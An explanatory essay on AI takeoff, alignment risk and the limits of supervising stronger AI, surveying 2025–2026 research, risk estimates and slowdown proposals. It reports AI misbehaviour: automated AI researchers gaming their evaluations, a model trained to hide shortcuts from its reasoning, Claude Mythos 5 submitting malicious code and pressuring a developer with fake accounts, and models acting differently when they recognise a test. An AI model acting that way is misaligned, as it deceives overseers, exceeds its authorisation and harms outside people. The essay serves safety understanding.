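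This calculation assumes that nobody ever repairs a flaw. If people or later AI systems had a 50% chance of fixing an inherited flaw at each generation, about 96% of such chains would be sound at any given time, however long they continued. Repair therefore matters more than near-perfect copying. But Ord warns that a single unaligned AI could deliberately corrupt all its successors. A flaw that an AI protects is much more dangerous than an accidental one, because the protection prevents repair.

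The failures probably wouldn't be independent, either. If some training methods nearly always preserve good aims and others often don't, more than 67% of chains would survive for the same average success rate, but a company that had chosen a bad method would fail repeatedly.

The most hopeful reply to these problems is that AI can also do alignment research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that well-directed AI systems will probably be among the best defences against carelessly built ones. If automation sped up alignment research as much as the rest of AI research, a one-year takeoff could include as much alignment work as a ten-year one.

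AI may not speed up alignment research as much as capabilities research, for two reasons. First, AI improves fastest at work that a computer can score, and alignment research often can't be scored that way. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Second, the company would have to trust an AI to do the research before the research had established which AIs could be trusted.

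A company could avoid the second problem by using systems that are capable enough to help but too weak to be dangerous, and having people check their work. Much of the disagreement about alignment is over whether this is possible. Optimists expect years of useful help from such systems, while pessimists think any AI able to solve the hard parts of alignment would already be dangerous.

### Less time for everything else

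A short takeoff would leave less time to find and fix these problems. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, a researcher at Forethought, imagine the events of the past century happening ten times as fast. In their scenario, the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum.

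Faster progress would be a problem because people wouldn't think any faster. If everything sped up equally, nothing important would change. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to living through a century of ordinary technological progress while awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. Ord similarly expects recursive self-improvement to speed up AI capabilities more than safety research, decisions inside companies or society's ability to respond.

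MacAskill and Moorhouse argue against treating alignment as all that matters. AI advisers could help people decide faster, and an aligned superintelligence might solve many problems by itself, but some decisions, such as who controls the most powerful systems, would come before an aligned superintelligence existed to advise on them.

### How likely is extinction?

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, hold the most pessimistic well-known view. They mean the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, nearly literally for any superintelligence built with methods like today's. They compare training to evolution, which selected people for having descendants but gave them a taste for sweet food and sex instead. Once people were clever enough, they invented artificial sweeteners and contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to leave AI with similarly unintended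 aims, which a powerful enough AI would pursue in ways nobody had seen in training. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) predicts "an unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI this decade.

Evolution is a loose comparison for AI training. It could shape people's behaviour only indirectly, through genes, and it had no mechanism for detecting contraception and responding to it. AI developers can inspect what a model does, choose its training data and retrain it. Belrose and Pope, who stressed such differences, put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at about 1%. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that retraining works only while the AI is too weak to prevent it.

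In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI will kill everyone at about 50%. This rough figure reflects his view that several basic disagreements about AI are unresolved and will probably stay that way until it is too late to change course. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), Irving thinks an AI would need only four kinds of skill to kill everyone: hacking, persuasion, hiding its thoughts, and planning and coordinating with other agents. He considers these very close to the skills that companies deliberately train for.

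Other estimates are lower. Tom's Hardware reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, sees a more than 10% chance that AI "could kill all humans" in the next ten years. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. When the question specified that the cause would be people's inability to control AI, the median rose to 10%. The two medians can't both be right, because a narrower event can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it. Different people answered the two questions, and the result suggests that few of them had a stable number in mind.

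These figures don't all measure the same thing. Hubinger's covers ten years, the survey question about AI in general had no deadline and included outcomes short of extinction, and Belrose and Pope's estimate concerns an AI takeover rather than deaths. None of them is based on past cases, because there aren't any. They are most useful as a rough record of how worried informed people are, and they range from 1% to near certainty, so expertise alone hasn't settled the question.

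The mathematician Timothy Gowers hasn't settled on how likely AI is to cause human extinction, but he has agreed to advise a new institute on AI safety. Jacob Tsimerman founded the institute after winning a Fields Medal and giving up mathematical research. Gowers (2026) explains his decision in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* He reasons that if mathematicians could cut the risk of extinction by just 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives on average. Nobody could measure so small a change, but with so many lives at stake, a person can be unsure about the danger and still want others to work on it.

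Amodei objects to treating the odds of disaster as fixed. He thinks people can make the risks "very small" if they build AI carefully, and in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) he calls the belief that doom is inevitable false and self-fulfilling. Irving agrees that people's choices will decide the outcome, but expects them to do worse. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts, without argument, that careful work will be enough. The complaint is fair, because careful methods that work on weaker systems might fail on stronger ones.

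### Slowing down

Companies could also gain more time by developing AI more slowly. In June 2026, Anthropic said the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause AI development (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). OpenAI said democratic governments should set the rules, rather than companies acting alone.

On 28 July, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies published the letter *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatures that day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" that a slowdown would require, but did not ask for a slowdown itself. Their reason was that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

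In September, Amodei went further and called for a slower pace. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI companies endorsed the idea within nine hours. Amodei believed that even an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time to improve alignment. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm like the one in the Hugging Face incident, but more capable, could take over computers across the whole internet.

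On 30 November, Amodei outlined a possible law that would require risk assessments, outside audits and independent evaluators inside companies. It would also limit recursive self-improvement and the general pace of AI progress. To limit self-improvement, he proposed that a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Anthropic will start with a voluntary wait of only 14 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic has also delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks.

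A wait like this would lengthen Ord's generation time. In the earlier example, each turn of the loop took a month and doubled software efficiency, so software became about 4,000 times as efficient in a year. Adding 14 days to each turn allows about eight turns in a year, for a 256-fold gain. Adding 60 days allows four turns and a 16-fold gain, and 90 days allows three turns and an eightfold gain.

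The real effect would be smaller, because the rule wouldn't stop people and older models from continuing the research. Each turn of the loop also takes longer than a month today, so an extra 60 days would slow it by a smaller proportion. The wait would matter most in the situation Amodei wants to prevent, in which each new model immediately starts work on the next. Lawmakers would also have to define "new model" carefully, or a company could avoid the wait by calling each improvement an update.

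OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a different limit the same day, on how much smarter than people AI is allowed to become. Companies would have to prove that their safeguards work before crossing each threshold. Altman and Brockman warned that even with perfect alignment, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

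The critics disagree. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning that established companies would use the rules to protect themselves from competitors. He told CBS News that worry about AI "is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Sacks would rather rely on product liability, under which companies pay for the harm they cause (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Mowshowitz and Amodei both want to keep liability but think it isn't enough. Liability is a particularly weak deterrent against the worst outcomes, since a company can't pay out more than it owns and nobody could sue after human extinction.

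*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) agrees that competition makes AI more dangerous, but questions whether the industry should regulate itself. Anthropic was leading the race when Amodei proposed slowing it, which is a reason to have somebody else write the rules but doesn't show that a slower pace would be a mistake.

Others doubt that a slowdown could happen. In June, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that it was "literally impossible" and that Elon Musk would never slow down (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*). Musk has since responded favourably to Amodei's September proposal, and Anthropic has delayed a model, so "impossible" was too strong. But endorsing a slower pace requires little of a company until it has to give up a lead. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin,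 2026) quotes Amodei's remark that American AI companies "are rarely more than a few months apart", which is why even six weeks matters to them.

Delay also has drawbacks. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and if AI speeds up medicine, some people will die because AI was delayed. An authoritarian government might also overtake companies that slowed down. For these reasons, Amodei calls a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", and wants the United States to keep restricting exports of advanced chips while it negotiates with China about safety.

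People who are more worried find his plan too weak. Irving wants a pause now, and Mowshowitz calls even the best practice at Anthropic "woefully inadequate". The 14-day wait is the easiest part of the plan to criticise. METR took 77 days to assess how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. A 90-day wait would leave time for an outside study of that length before a new model began work on its successor, but 14 days would barely be enough to start one.

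## What experiments show about supervising stronger systems

Nobody can test supervision on a superintelligence yet, so researchers test it across smaller gaps in ability. They have a weak model supervise a stronger one, or ask people to judge answers they couldn't have worked out themselves. The experimenters already know the right answers, so they can count the supervisor's mistakes.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

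OpenAI ran the best-known experiment of this kind, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023). The researchers trained a small model on a task and used it to label new examples. They then trained a much larger model on those labels, including the wrong ones, and trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels for comparison. If, for example, the small model scores 60%, and the larger model scores 75% with the small model's labels and 90% with correct ones, the larger model has recovered half of the gap between 60% and 90%.

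When GPT-4 was trained on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2, which dates from 2019, it typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two models on language tasks. It could outperform its teacher because it had already learned the relevant skills in pretraining, and the labels only had to show which skill the task required. When the researchers changed the training so that GPT-4 could keep answers it was confident about, it recovered nearly 80% of the gap.

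Results were worse on other tasks. On chess puzzles, the recovered share fell as the student got larger. In predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the student rarely recovered more than a fifth. This result matters most for alignment, because companies use such predictions to teach models how to behave.

The researchers pointed out two ways the experiment is easier than the real problem. First, GPT-4 was trained on plenty of human writing about these tasks, but nobody has written about tasks that only a superintelligence can do. Second, GPT-2's mistakes are erratic and hard to copy, while people make systematic mistakes that a capable model could learn to reproduce. Letting the student rely on its own confident answers has a further drawback in alignment, where the supervisor needs to find out whether those answers can be trusted.

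*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) explains some of this mathematically. Under certain assumptions, a student beats its teacher by at least as much as the two disagree, so a student that copies its teacher perfectly is not guaranteed to improve on it. Training too long on the teacher's labels makes the student copy the teacher's mistakes. A good student therefore improves by disagreeing with its teacher, but a misaligned student would also disagree. The experimenters could tell the difference because they had the correct labels.

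### People with assistants and debaters

People can also use AI to judge AI. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues gave people without special training hard exam questions and questions about long texts they had little time to read (*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, 2022). Participants who could chat with an AI assistant that was often wrong did substantially better than the assistant alone or people working without it, apparently because they could catch some of its mistakes.

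Another method is debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. Researchers hope that lies are harder to defend than to expose. Akbir Khan and colleagues tested this in 2024 with questions about short stories that the debaters could read and the judges couldn't. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help. But those judges lacked information rather than ability, and the debaters could supply what was missing by quoting the story. A Google DeepMind study the same year got mixed results when the judge was a weaker model that had all the information.

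More recent evidence from human judges is less encouraging. *Confirmation bias* (2025) tested simple forms of assistance on people who knew that the AI was usually but not always right, and found no overall benefit, though showing arguments for both answers did help when the AI was wrong. In a second study, participants did their own research online and became more confident in the AI's answers, even the wrong ones. A reanalysis suggested that earlier experiments had worked partly because the human judges knew things the models didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

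### What happens when the gap widens

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct attempt to measure how supervision changes with the gap in ability between supervisor and system. It treats supervision as a contest between a weaker supervisor and a stronger system that tries to get past it. The researchers gave both sides chess-style ratings and fitted curves to the results of four games played by language models. In one game, the supervisor looks for a hidden weakness in code.

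Engels and colleagues also studied supervision in stages, in which a trusted AI checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. The gap at each stage is smaller, but every stage has to succeed. Suppose a supervisor succeeds 50% of the time against a system rated 400 points higher, 76% against one rated 200 points higher and 85% against one rated 100 points higher. Covering the 400 points in two stages would succeed 58% of the time (0.76²), but using four stages would succeed only 52% of the time (0.85⁴). More stages help only up to a point, and they calculated the best number of stages for each game.

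| Game | Chance that supervision succeeds across a 400-point gap |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia (a party game with hidden roles) | 13.5% |
| Finding backdoors in code | 10.0% |
| War games | 9.4% |

The success rates fall further as the supervised systems get stronger. Even debate, the best of the four methods, fails about half the time, which would be far too often for a system that could do irreversible harm.

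These figures probably understate what a company could do, because the stronger player in each game is trying to win, while a real AI might not try to deceive anyone. A company could also combine several checks, repeat them and look inside the model. But 400 points may be a small gap compared with the gap between people and a superintelligence, and a curve fitted to the models of 2025 might not hold for a much larger gap.

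### AI as an alignment researcher

If people can't keep up, AI might do the alignment research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight AI research needs and the oversight it gets, and argues that automation could narrow or widen it. AI can read far more code and results than people can, but automated research also produces far more to check.

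Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report the most encouraging result in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They chose ten kinds of misbehaviour that benchmarks can already measure, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). For each, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small open model. Each copy read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on one chip and got back scores on three to five benchmarks, without ever seeing the test questions.

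The scoring made it hard to succeed by exploiting one flawed test. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmark scores with a geometric mean, so a method that solved one benchmark completely but didn't help on another scored zero. They also rejected methods that made the model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. For all ten failures, the top method improved the model's score on a benchmark the AI researchers hadn't known about. Methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. When the AI researchers had only one benchmark to improve, the gains didn't carry over.

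Chen and colleagues then compared the AI with 28 people who had an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and their ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Giving the AI a human idea to start from didn't improve its results. The AI cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person.

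The comparison favored the AI because the people couldn't test their ideas and revise them. The AI's result was also the best of about 150 scored attempts, so some of its lead was luck. Even a large reduction in a failure can leave most of it in place. In two sets of follow-up runs on sycophancy, the complete system closed only 23% and 29% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score.

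Another experiment more closely resembles a takeoff, because a weaker AI aligned a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. After Sonnet had spent about 60 hours and made more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of all ten failures. The released version, which had Anthropic's full training, scored 72%. Sonnet's best attempt used about 2,400 training examples, while published alignment methods for other models have used hundreds of thousands.

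But the two models were almost equally capable. Sonnet 5 scores 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and Opus 4.8 scores 158. If a doubling of effective compute adds about 4.5 points, as Cunningham and colleagues found, Opus 4.8's lead corresponds to roughly a third more effective compute. A chain of such small steps could span a large gap in capability, but the experiment tested only one step, and people had already chosen which ten failures to look for.

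Chen and colleagues also caught the AI researchers cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In two-thirds of these cases, the AI resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. None of the cheating attempts became a reported result. However, these AI researchers made little effort to hide what they did, and Chen and colleagues warn that one that tried harder could manipulate its evaluations.

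They see two other obstacles. A new or rare kind of misbehaviour has no benchmark, so AI has no score to improve. And some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, which would make each experiment slow. Alignment research could then fall behind capabilities research, where results often come sooner.

### Choosing what to work on

Much alignment research can't be scored. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automating this part could fail even if the AI is honest. In that scenario, the AI makes systematic mistakes that neither people nor other AI systems notice, and the company becomes confident in a wrong safety case. This is arguably worse than finding no solution, because a company that knows it has failed can stop.

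*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models judge whether a research proposal is worth pursuing. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety experiments, and experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and scored them again. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals about which the researchers felt strongly and whose scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale. They estimate that another researcher would pick the higher-scoring proposal 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked it 60% of the time.

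Even 60% may overstate the model's ability, because a model that guesses on 92 pairs has about a 4% chance of doing that well. If 20 models guessed independently, there would be about an even chance that at least one of them reached 60%. Nearly all the models in the study scored within two standard deviations of chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, even though they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on pairs of proposals that addressed different questions, so a different set-up might bring out more ability.

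The human answers are also an unreliable standard. Before discussing the proposals, the researchers agreed with each other only about 53% of the time, and the 77% figure applies only to the clearest cases. One reader of *TASTE* calculated that people had spent about ten minutes on each proposal and objected that neither they nor the models had enough time to form a considered view. Nobody ran the proposed experiments, so a model that disagreed with the researchers could have been right.

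Together, TASTE and Chen and colleagues' results suggest that AI can already improve alignment wherever people have defined a score for it, but can't yet be relied on to decide what is worth measuring. METR found the same weakness when it asked models to design new tests of AI.

### A penalty that hid the evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and supervisors can read it for signs of bad intentions. This only works if training doesn't teach a model to leave those signs out. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google that accidentally taught a model to do so. Google was penalising the model for shortcuts, meaning ways of getting a high score without doing the task as intended, and an error applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning too.

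Google's accompanying safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), reports that over the course of training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who looked only for open mentions could therefore have caught 89% of the shortcuts at the start of training but only 64% by the end, even though the reasoning looked much cleaner.

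When the grader could no longer see the reasoning in a comparable run, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model's silence about shortcuts in the other run. The run was small and Google didn't use it to make a product, so the effect could be larger or smaller in a leading model. Google cites the case as an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning.

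A model may also be able to control its reasoning without any such accident. Cheng (2026) reports in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, is better than any current model at controlling what appears in its written reasoning when asked to. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark that measures this ability didn't exist yet.

### Better behaviour or better recognition of tests

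In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5's hacking skills on a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on, and Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the test that affected real people or organisations in nine of the 43 runs. In one, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the developer. The institute says no harm resulted.

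The institute tested whether the model attacked because it thought everything was part of the simulation. It replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, but the model attacked just as often. When the institute asked it separately, the model often said such an attack would be harmful. The model may not have believed that the target was real, but the result fits the worry that an AI can understand what people want and still do something else.

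Newer Claude models attacked less in the replayed scenario, but they also remarked more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models recognising the test. The improvement would be a reason to expect good behaviour outside tests only if it came from better training.

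In 2025, researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI trained OpenAI's model o3 not to act covertly against its instructions. In their tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model also became more likely to mention that it was being tested, and the researchers found causal evidence that this awareness made covert actions rarer. They couldn't say how much of the improvement would remain without this awareness.

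An AI that mistakes reality for a test could also do real damage without wanting to hurt anyone. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. In each test, the model was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet.

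Finding these cases also involved using AI to supervise AI. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but missed others that should have been in the search. It later scanned about 481 million, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an automatic filter had flagged. A person working full time would have needed about 77 years to read those at one minute each. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is reassuring to the extent that Claude reliably judges transcripts from other Claude models.

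### The models that the public doesn't see

In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

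The case shows that tests can catch a problem and that a company will sometimes act on the result, despite strong competition. It also shows that alignment doesn't automatically improve from one model to the next. Judging progress by released models can be misleading, because if companies hold back the models that do badly, the released ones will look steadily better even if training produces just as many bad ones as before.

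Outsiders can't easily tell how OpenAI got from one model to the other. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to know whether they just trained the models to do well on those benchmarks. After the summer's incidents, both OpenAI and Anthropic said they had slowed reinforcement learning to improve safety. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found significant shortcomings, including weak connections between what the benchmarks measure and what happens in the world. A company that retrained a model until it passed such tests would fix the failures they measure, but might leave others.

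### Low risk because of limited ability

Anthropic's published estimates of the risk from misalignment have risen slightly. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues called the risk of the company's models contributing to a catastrophe "very low, but not fully negligible" in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025). By August 2026, Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

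Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that rating for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the rating was right for Anthropic's models as of July, but mainly because those models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

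Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report and had much less access than METR's team had for its later study of research speed. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions during the company's review.

If the risk of catastrophe is low because models have limited ability, it can rise quickly as they become more capable, even if alignment gets no worse. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of having dangerous aims, and a model with such aims has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. The overall risk is one in 10,000. If a more capable successor is just as likely to have dangerous aims but would succeed half the time, the risk is one in 20. To keep the risk at one in 10,000, its developer would have to cut the chance of dangerous aims from 10% to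 0.02%, and would need tests that could distinguish between those two levels.

No experiment so far comes close to testing how well people could supervise a superintelligence. Researchers measured supervision most precisely when they had an answer key, which nobody would have for work that only a superintelligence can do. They can use tests on current models to find failures and learn which training methods reduce them, but they can't establish that those methods would still work on an AI that understands the tests better than the people who wrote them.

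It is also getting harder to tell when limited ability stops being a safeguard. In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit on what the model could do. METR still thought the model probably couldn't reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because it sometimes misread subtle instructions and made poor choices on an open-ended research task. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes, and that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger.
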